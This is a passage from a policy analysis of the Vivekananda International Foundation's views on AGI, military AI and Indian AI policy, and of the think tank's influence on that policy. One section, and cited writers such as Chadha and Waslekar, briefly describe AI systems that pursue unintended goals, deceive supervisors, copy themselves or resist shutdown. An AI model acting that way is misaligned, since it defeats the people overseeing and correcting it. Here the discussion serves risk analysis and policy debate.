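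A large lead in AGI is therefore plausible but far from certain, and it would not guarantee permanent control. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An AGI might give the leading country more ways to stop a rival, such as sabotaging its data centres, but that country would still have to be willing to risk a war.

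The claim that AGI will make nuclear weapons obsolete is the weakest part. A missile submarine on patrol has few links to outside networks, so an attacker could not simply hack it remotely. AGI might help to find submarines, or to plant faults in their software before they sailed. Both would take sensors, agents and time, and a single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. The more realistic danger is that a government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still had one.

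The proposals also fit the argument badly. If the first country to reach AGI shuts out the rest, India would be spending heavily on a race it is almost certain to lose, and it would do better to seek an agreement that no country should win. If the first country does not shut out the rest, a national programme makes more sense, because it would give India skilled people, a fallback and some bargaining power, but "digitally enslaved" is then an exaggeration.

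### Gupta on risk, race and regulation

Gupta had raised some of the same issues six weeks earlier in his welcome to Lal's Vimarsh lecture, which the Vivekananda International Foundation published. His tone was calmer than the Sudhakaran report's, and he did not mention quantum computers. He said AI would bring "tremendous benefits" to health, farming and education, but also "grave risks". He expected general AI to push people out of decisions. He also warned that lethal autonomous weapons were "round the corner", that an AI arms race had already begun and that cybersecurity would become harder. He thought it was still unclear whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

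He concluded that "AI's advance is unstoppable", so he urged India to invest and to set its own standards "before others steal the march". He also wanted India to take an active part in global debates on regulation.

These recommendations are sensible, but the argument for them relies heavily on the claim that AI is "unstoppable". Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they depend on chips from a few factories. Governments could agree to slow them down, much as they have restricted nuclear tests. Competition between Washington and Beijing makes such an agreement difficult but not impossible. If Gupta meant that India alone cannot stop AI, he was clearly right. But a diplomat who treats the pace of AI as fixed will have less to ask for in the debate on regulation.

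Gupta's account of autonomous weapons was out of date. Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, and said they already existed. The Israeli Harpy, which India had bought years earlier, circles over an area and dives on radars that it detects. Pradhan was writing for the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), the defence ministry's institute that Gupta once headed, and reported that India prefers flexible, voluntary commitments that keep humans accountable. In December 2023 India was one of four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons. Gupta did not say whether India should keep or change this position.

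### Military AI

VIF's main text on military AI is *Unleashing Tomorrow*, the event report on a talk held on 5 December 2024. The speaker, Shrenik Zaveri, managed AI products at Cisco, the American network equipment maker. His colleague Aseem Asthana added remarks on language models, quantum computing and blockchain. Vinod Anand, a retired brigadier and VIF senior fellow, chaired the event.

The Vivekananda International Foundation report traces military AI from research in the 1950s, through the expert systems of the 1980s, to today's drones. The current uses it lists are uncrewed land, air and underwater vehicles, software that combines satellite and sensor data for commanders, training simulations, and cyber defence. It describes the present aim as "human-machine teaming", in which AI supports soldiers without replacing them.

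That is more reassuring than Gupta's forecast that AI will push people out of decisions, and the report does not reconcile the two. A commander may formally approve every strike and still have only seconds to check what the software recommends. If the enemy's software is faster, the commander will be under pressure to check less. Saraswat, the former dean of VIF's technology centre, addressed this problem at another organisation's event, a dialogue in New Delhi in January 2026. *India's AI Gambit* (2026), Strategic Foresight Group's account of the dialogue, records his warning that autonomous weapons and AI-driven command shorten the cycle in which forces observe, decide and act. He called keeping a human in the loop an ethical and strategic issue.

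*Unleashing Tomorrow* gives the dangers much less space than the benefits. It mentions insecure systems, poor data and a shortage of skilled people, and warns that AI weapons could cause an "uncontrollable arms race" and unintended escalation. It does not discuss how escalation might happen or how India could prevent it. Most of the recommendations concern self-reliance, including Indian chips and Indian communications systems for the armed forces. Participants also wanted more research on protection against quantum attacks, which is a more practical response to quantum computers than the previous month's plan for quantum AGI.

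The report does not assess any Indian weapon, exercise or doctrine, so it is an introduction for a general audience. VIF's journal adds little. Jeganaathan (2026), in *Tech and Terror*, examined how Pakistan uses modified commercial drones to move weapons and drugs into India, but the abstract does not mention AI. In a review of Indian writing on military AI, the Oslo peace research institute PRIO named three think tanks as examples: the Observer Research Foundation, MP-IDSA and the Centre for Land Warfare Studies. VIF's absence is surprising because the foundation has so many retired officers.

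### Loss of control over AI itself

A country could build all its own AI and still lose control of it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results, and a system may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its supervisors, copy itself to other computers or resist attempts to switch it off. An Indian AGI that did this would endanger India as much as an American one would.

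VIF's public work mentions this danger only in passing. Gupta gave it one sentence. Bishoyi's report on the Sudhakaran talk mentions that AGI could replicate itself and evolve, but assumes throughout that whoever builds it will control it. In February 2025, VIF's *Artificial General Intelligence* tag page listed only that talk. None of the journal's abstracts since 2022 deals with AGI. The closest is that of Katheria's article on criminal justice, which addresses what happens after an autonomous system causes harm. It raises a useful question for courts by arguing that laws based on human intent struggle to assign blame in such cases.

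MP-IDSA has gone further. In *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, Chadha (2026) compared AGI with the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. In the Mahabharata, the warrior Ashwatthama fires it in anger and then cannot call it back. Chadha, a retired colonel, warned that AGI might stop being a tool that humans control, and might copy itself or deceive people to survive. He also cited the 2023 statement by leading scientists that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

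Chadha had similar fears but reached almost the opposite conclusion from that of the VIF meeting. He rejected a "winner-takes-all approach" and proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and sends inspectors to check how well countries apply them. He thought India could lead the effort because it stands outside the rivalry of the great powers.

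The comparison with the Brahmastra understates the problem, because the Brahmastra has no aims of its own and a skilled warrior could recall it. The proposed body would also need a way to punish offenders. Countries take the Task Force seriously because banks avoid countries it blacklists, and Chadha did not identify an equivalent for AI. Even so, his paper deals with a danger that winning the race would not remove. The paper carries MP-IDSA's disclaimer that the views are his own.

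Other Indian writers have taken up the subject. Ram Madhav of the India Foundation, another New Delhi think tank, quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". In October, the Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence.

The most specific proposals came from the January dialogue that NatStrat co-hosted and Saraswat addressed. Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group asked India's National Security Council to look for ways to stop or regulate imports of models that might help make biological or chemical weapons, disrupt nuclear weapons, replicate themselves or go "out-of-control". He also wanted a security assessment for every model that India builds or imports, and a unit to track new threats hour by hour. Import controls would do little about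 models that anyone can download. Assessments are more promising, because the same testers could look for a foreign company's hidden instructions and for a model's own tendency to deceive. India could also set up a testing team without first building an AGI.

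## Influence on Indian AI policy

VIF could influence Indian AI policy by sending its people into government, by getting officials to listen, or by making recommendations that the government adopts. Appointments are public, but an appointment matters for AI policy only if the person then worked on AI and pushed for something VIF had argued for. To prove access, we would need to know which officials listened and what they were responsible for, because the electronics and IT ministry runs most AI policy and many other officials have no say in it. It is even harder to prove that the government adopted VIF's advice, because the advice would have to come before the decision and differ from what everyone else was recommending. Ideally, an official would also credit it.

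VIF has an impressive record of government appointments, but its access to the officials who make AI policy is poorly documented. There is almost no evidence that the government has adopted its advice on AI.

### From VIF to the prime minister's office

Ajit Doval left VIF in May 2014 to become Modi's national security adviser. Nripendra Misra, a retired civil servant on VIF's executive council, became the prime minister's principal secretary, and P.K. Mishra, who had worked for Modi in Gujarat, became additional principal secretary. *The brains behind Modi Sarkar*, an investigation for the magazine Tehelka (Singh 2014), traced all three to VIF and reported that Doval was advising Modi before the government took office. Misra had headed the telecoms regulator, and the law barred its former heads from taking another government job, so the new government changed the law.

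Mishra's connection with VIF is the least clear. Donthi called him a member but did not describe his work there. In June 2014, Open magazine mentioned a VIF senior fellow named P.K. Mishra who had written a book on Bangladeshi migrants, but this may be a different person.

These reports from 2014 and 2017 show that people from VIF had reached the top of government, but the reports came out before India had a national AI strategy. Doval and Mishra were both still in senior posts when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. In January 2023 Doval and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, also launched a programme of cooperation on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. This is the closest link between a former head of VIF and AI policy, but nobody has traced the idea to VIF. Doval had earlier focused on other issues. *India's National Security Advisor*, a profile by RUSI,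 the London defence institute that had worked with him at VIF, described him as "a cautious hawk with a strong focus on internal security".

Saraswat, the former dean of VIF's technology centre, is a more promising case of possible influence. In January 2015 he joined NITI Aayog, which published India's first national AI strategy in June 2018. But the strategy's slogan was "AI for All", and it concentrated on uses in health, farming, education, cities and transport, whereas VIF's guests later worried mostly about foreign control. If Saraswat raised that worry inside NITI Aayog, it had little effect on the document. He had also run India's weapons laboratories before he joined VIF, so he would already have known about dependence on foreign technology.

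### Officials at VIF's talks

VIF's reports on its July and November 2024 AI talks both record that "senior government officials" took part, but neither gives their names or ministries. They could have been the people running the IndiaAI Mission or officials from departments with no role in AI.

VIF named the speakers at an earlier event, a September 2023 conference on AI and internal security held with the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry, a business lobby. Most were former officials, according to VIF's conference report. Prakash Singh, a retired head of the Border Security Force, gave the keynote. Open had listed him as a member of VIF's advisory board in 2014. Gulshan Rai, a former national cyber security coordinator, suggested that AI tools could have helped prevent attacks like the one on Mumbai in 2008. Arvind Gupta, VIF's director, said that India had recorded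 about 1.4 million cyber security incidents in 2022, and called for Indian technology that would be less vulnerable to outside threats.

VIF can also attract serving officials as speakers. Its list of science and technology talks includes one on compound semiconductors by Suma Varughese, a director general at the Defence Research and Development Organisation. But Varughese was explaining the technology to VIF's audience, so the talk is not evidence that officials take VIF's advice.

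Other think tanks had a more visible role in the government's preparations for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The electronics and IT ministry gave official status to a closed meeting in New Delhi that Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation helped to organise. The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, attended, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), the British research group that convened it. The Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) covers 22 events that the foundation held, and presents their conclusions as a contribution to the leaders' declaration. This is the foundation's assessment of its own influence, though it could be checked against the declaration. There is no public sign that VIF had a comparable role.

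### VIF's advice and the government's decisions

Most of what VIF's speakers and participants recommended in 2024 was already under way.

| Advice at VIF | Government action | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Invest heavily in AI (July 2024) | Approved the IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | The government |
| Set up AI innovation hubs across India (July 2024) | Funded technology hubs at universities through a programme that began in December 2018 | The government |
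| Plan for AI in schools (July 2024) | The national school board introduced AI as an optional subject in 2019 | The government |
| Speed up and enlarge the mission (October 2024) | Raised the number of AI processors from a target of 10,000 to about 38,000 (late 2025) | VIF, but the tender had opened in August 2024 |
| Write Indian standards for AI products (October 2024) | Issued governance guidelines (November 2025) | VIF, but drafting had begun in November 2023 |
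| Create a commission on superintelligence and a mission for AGI (November 2024) | No such body announced | Not adopted |

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years, or about 1.2 billion US dollars. Much of it pays for computing. The government first planned to buy its own cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) but later decided to subsidise companies' use of GPUs instead, as Vipra explains in *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025). *Transforming India with AI* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts the subsidised price at 65 rupees an hour, well under one US dollar. The government also chose twelve organisations from more than 500 applicants to build Indian models. They include Sarvam AI and BharatGen, an academic consortium whose model supports 22 Indian languages.

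The report on VIF's July 2024 meeting does not mention the mission, which the cabinet had approved four months before the meeting. In October, Gupta welcomed the mission's plan for shared computing. He wanted the government to widen the mission's scope and speed up implementation, which he called "generally India's weak point".

Gupta probably misdated the mission to 2018 because he confused it with NITI Aayog's national strategy of that year, which set out priorities but did not come with 10,000 crore rupees. He may have been thinking of the programme that funded the university hubs, which also dates from 2018 and covers AI. The error affects his criticism because a mission from 2018 would have been six years old and badly behind schedule, while the real one was seven months old.

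The increase in GPUs is the best candidate for VIF's influence, because Gupta had asked for a bigger mission and the government delivered one. But the tender was already open when he spoke, and almost everyone in Indian AI wanted more processors. The government also had a more pressing reason to hurry after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Officials were evidently measuring themselves against DeepSeek, since the Press Information Bureau boasted that March, in *India's AI Revolution* (2025), that India's planned 18,693 GPUs amounted to nearly nine times DeepSeek's capacity.

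The government chose a lighter approach to regulation than the AI laws called for at VIF's July meeting. The ministry's draft report of January 2025 recommended enforcing existing laws, making AI systems more transparent to regulators and coordinating policy centrally. The final guidelines, published in November 2025, also relied mainly on existing law. They named loss of control over AI and threats to national security as risks to manage. VIF's speakers had raised both subjects, but so had scientists and governments around the world. The guidelines are also not the technical standards for products that Gupta had in mind.

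Vipra instead attributes much of India's AI policy to the government reacting to whatever bothers it politically, an explanation that doesn't require think tank influence. In April 2023 the ministry said it had no plans to regulate AI. In March 2024 it told large technology companies to get permission before releasing models, then withdrew the demand after 15 days of criticism. Vipra cites language models' descriptions of certain politicians as one of the things that provoked such reactions.

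VIF's most distinctive advice was its November 2024 proposal for a superintelligence commission and an AGI mission. The government has created neither. Hardly anyone else in India was asking for them, so creating either would have been strong evidence of VIF's influence. The IndiaAI Mission's seven parts cover computing, applications, data, models, skills, start-ups and safety, but not AGI. The nearest match is a research fund of about $12 billion for emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, which Modi announced in November 2025. The fund is much broader than anything the VIF meeting proposed.

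### NatStrat and the wider debate

NatStrat, another New Delhi think tank, is a good comparison because its head, Pankaj Saran, is also a former deputy national security adviser. In January 2026 it co-hosted the dialogue at which Sundeep Waslekar of the Strategic Foresight Group called for security checks on AI models. Alok Joshi, chairman of the government's National Security Advisory Board, launched the group's report there, and Saran wrote its foreword. In the report, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) argue that India should add "AI for Sovereignty, Science and Security" to its policy of "AI for All". They think India puts too much effort into applications and too little into scientific discovery.

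They also propose a National AI Council under the prime minister, a national mission on AI for science and at least doubling the number of GPUs by 2028. These proposals are easier to check than VIF's call for heavy investment because each includes an institution, a number or a date. The Strategic Foresight Group also named several attendees, including Preeti Banzal from the principal scientific adviser's office, which is much better evidence of access than VIF's references to unnamed officials.

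The group said the dialogue was "probably the first time" that senior policymakers in India had discussed the security risks of increasingly autonomous AI. VIF had held its talk on AGI and national security 14 months earlier, and says senior officials attended. The group's claim may still be true in a narrow sense, because VIF's meeting focused more on the risk of a foreign power controlling AGI than on the risk of AGI escaping control. VIF deserves some credit for raising AGI early, but its talk evidently made little impression on others working on the subject in the same city.

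NatStrat has not shown that it changes policy either. On out-of-control AI, Waslekar and colleagues followed the government, asking it to work out how to apply the relevant provisions of guidelines it had issued two months earlier.

Saraswat gave the keynote at the January dialogue by video, and NatStrat published his essay based on it the next month. He praised India's digital identity and payment systems for reducing dependence on foreign technology, and cited the national AI strategy and support for chip factories as progress. He also wanted India to learn from American private-sector research, Chinese long-term planning and European rules on accountability. Most of this is existing government policy, explained by a serving official. His articles for VIF's journal may also carry ideas from the government to the think tank. NatStrat's byline for him mentions NITI Aayog but not VIF. Manan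 Suri, a chip researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, has also spoken at both VIF and NatStrat, so they seem to draw on the same small circle of experts.

Writers on Indian AI policy seldom seem to use VIF's work. Vipra's article cites Carnegie India's research on regulation and talent, but nothing by VIF. The PRIO review of military AI also leaves out VIF, though it draws on the journal of the United Service Institution, an old military research body. These are only two surveys, and Vipra deals mostly with civilian policy, while PRIO presents the think tanks it names as examples. *India's National Security Strategy*, Nachiappan's August 2026 brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies, does not mention VIF either, but it cites no think tanks at all. It describes the government's aim as resilience and bargaining power rather than complete technological independence, which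 is close to Saraswat's position and far from the "AGI supremacy" sought at VIF's November meeting.

### Influence without a paper trail

VIF's influence may not show up in publications and citations, because a former director who sees the prime minister every week can pass on its views in person. An analyst at another Delhi think tank told Donthi that "in theory" VIF had a hotline to the national security adviser. A former foreign ministry official said that Doval wanted government funding to go only to right-wing think tanks such as VIF, while the foreign secretary preferred a wider range. Another of Donthi's sources said that when a senior VIF member was having trouble with colleagues in the BJP, Doval visited him and sat in his office for about an hour, after which the trouble stopped. All three sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit the public record of appointments. Outsiders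 also cannot judge what VIF's private briefs for officials achieve.

This is a good argument about VIF's standing in general, but it is much weaker on AI. None of these stories concerns technology, and VIF's known connections are to the prime minister's office and the security establishment rather than to the ministry in charge of the IndiaAI Mission. It is also hard to believe that an organisation closely involved in the mission would have misdated it by six years.

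VIF might instead have helped to make technological dependence a political issue, but its language is too common for any influence to be traced. Business Today reported in June 2026, for example, that Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan had warned of "technological colonisation". His company is building models with government support, so he has little need of VIF to reach an audience. The American restriction that June probably persuaded more Indians that dependence is a problem than any think tank had.

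VIF's connections could become more useful if India's National Security Council takes on more responsibility for AI. Waslekar and colleagues want the council to watch for extreme threats from AI and run exercises on AI-enabled attacks. VIF's strongest ties are to the national security adviser's office, where Gupta used to work. However, Saran of NatStrat also worked there, and NatStrat already has a detailed set of proposals.
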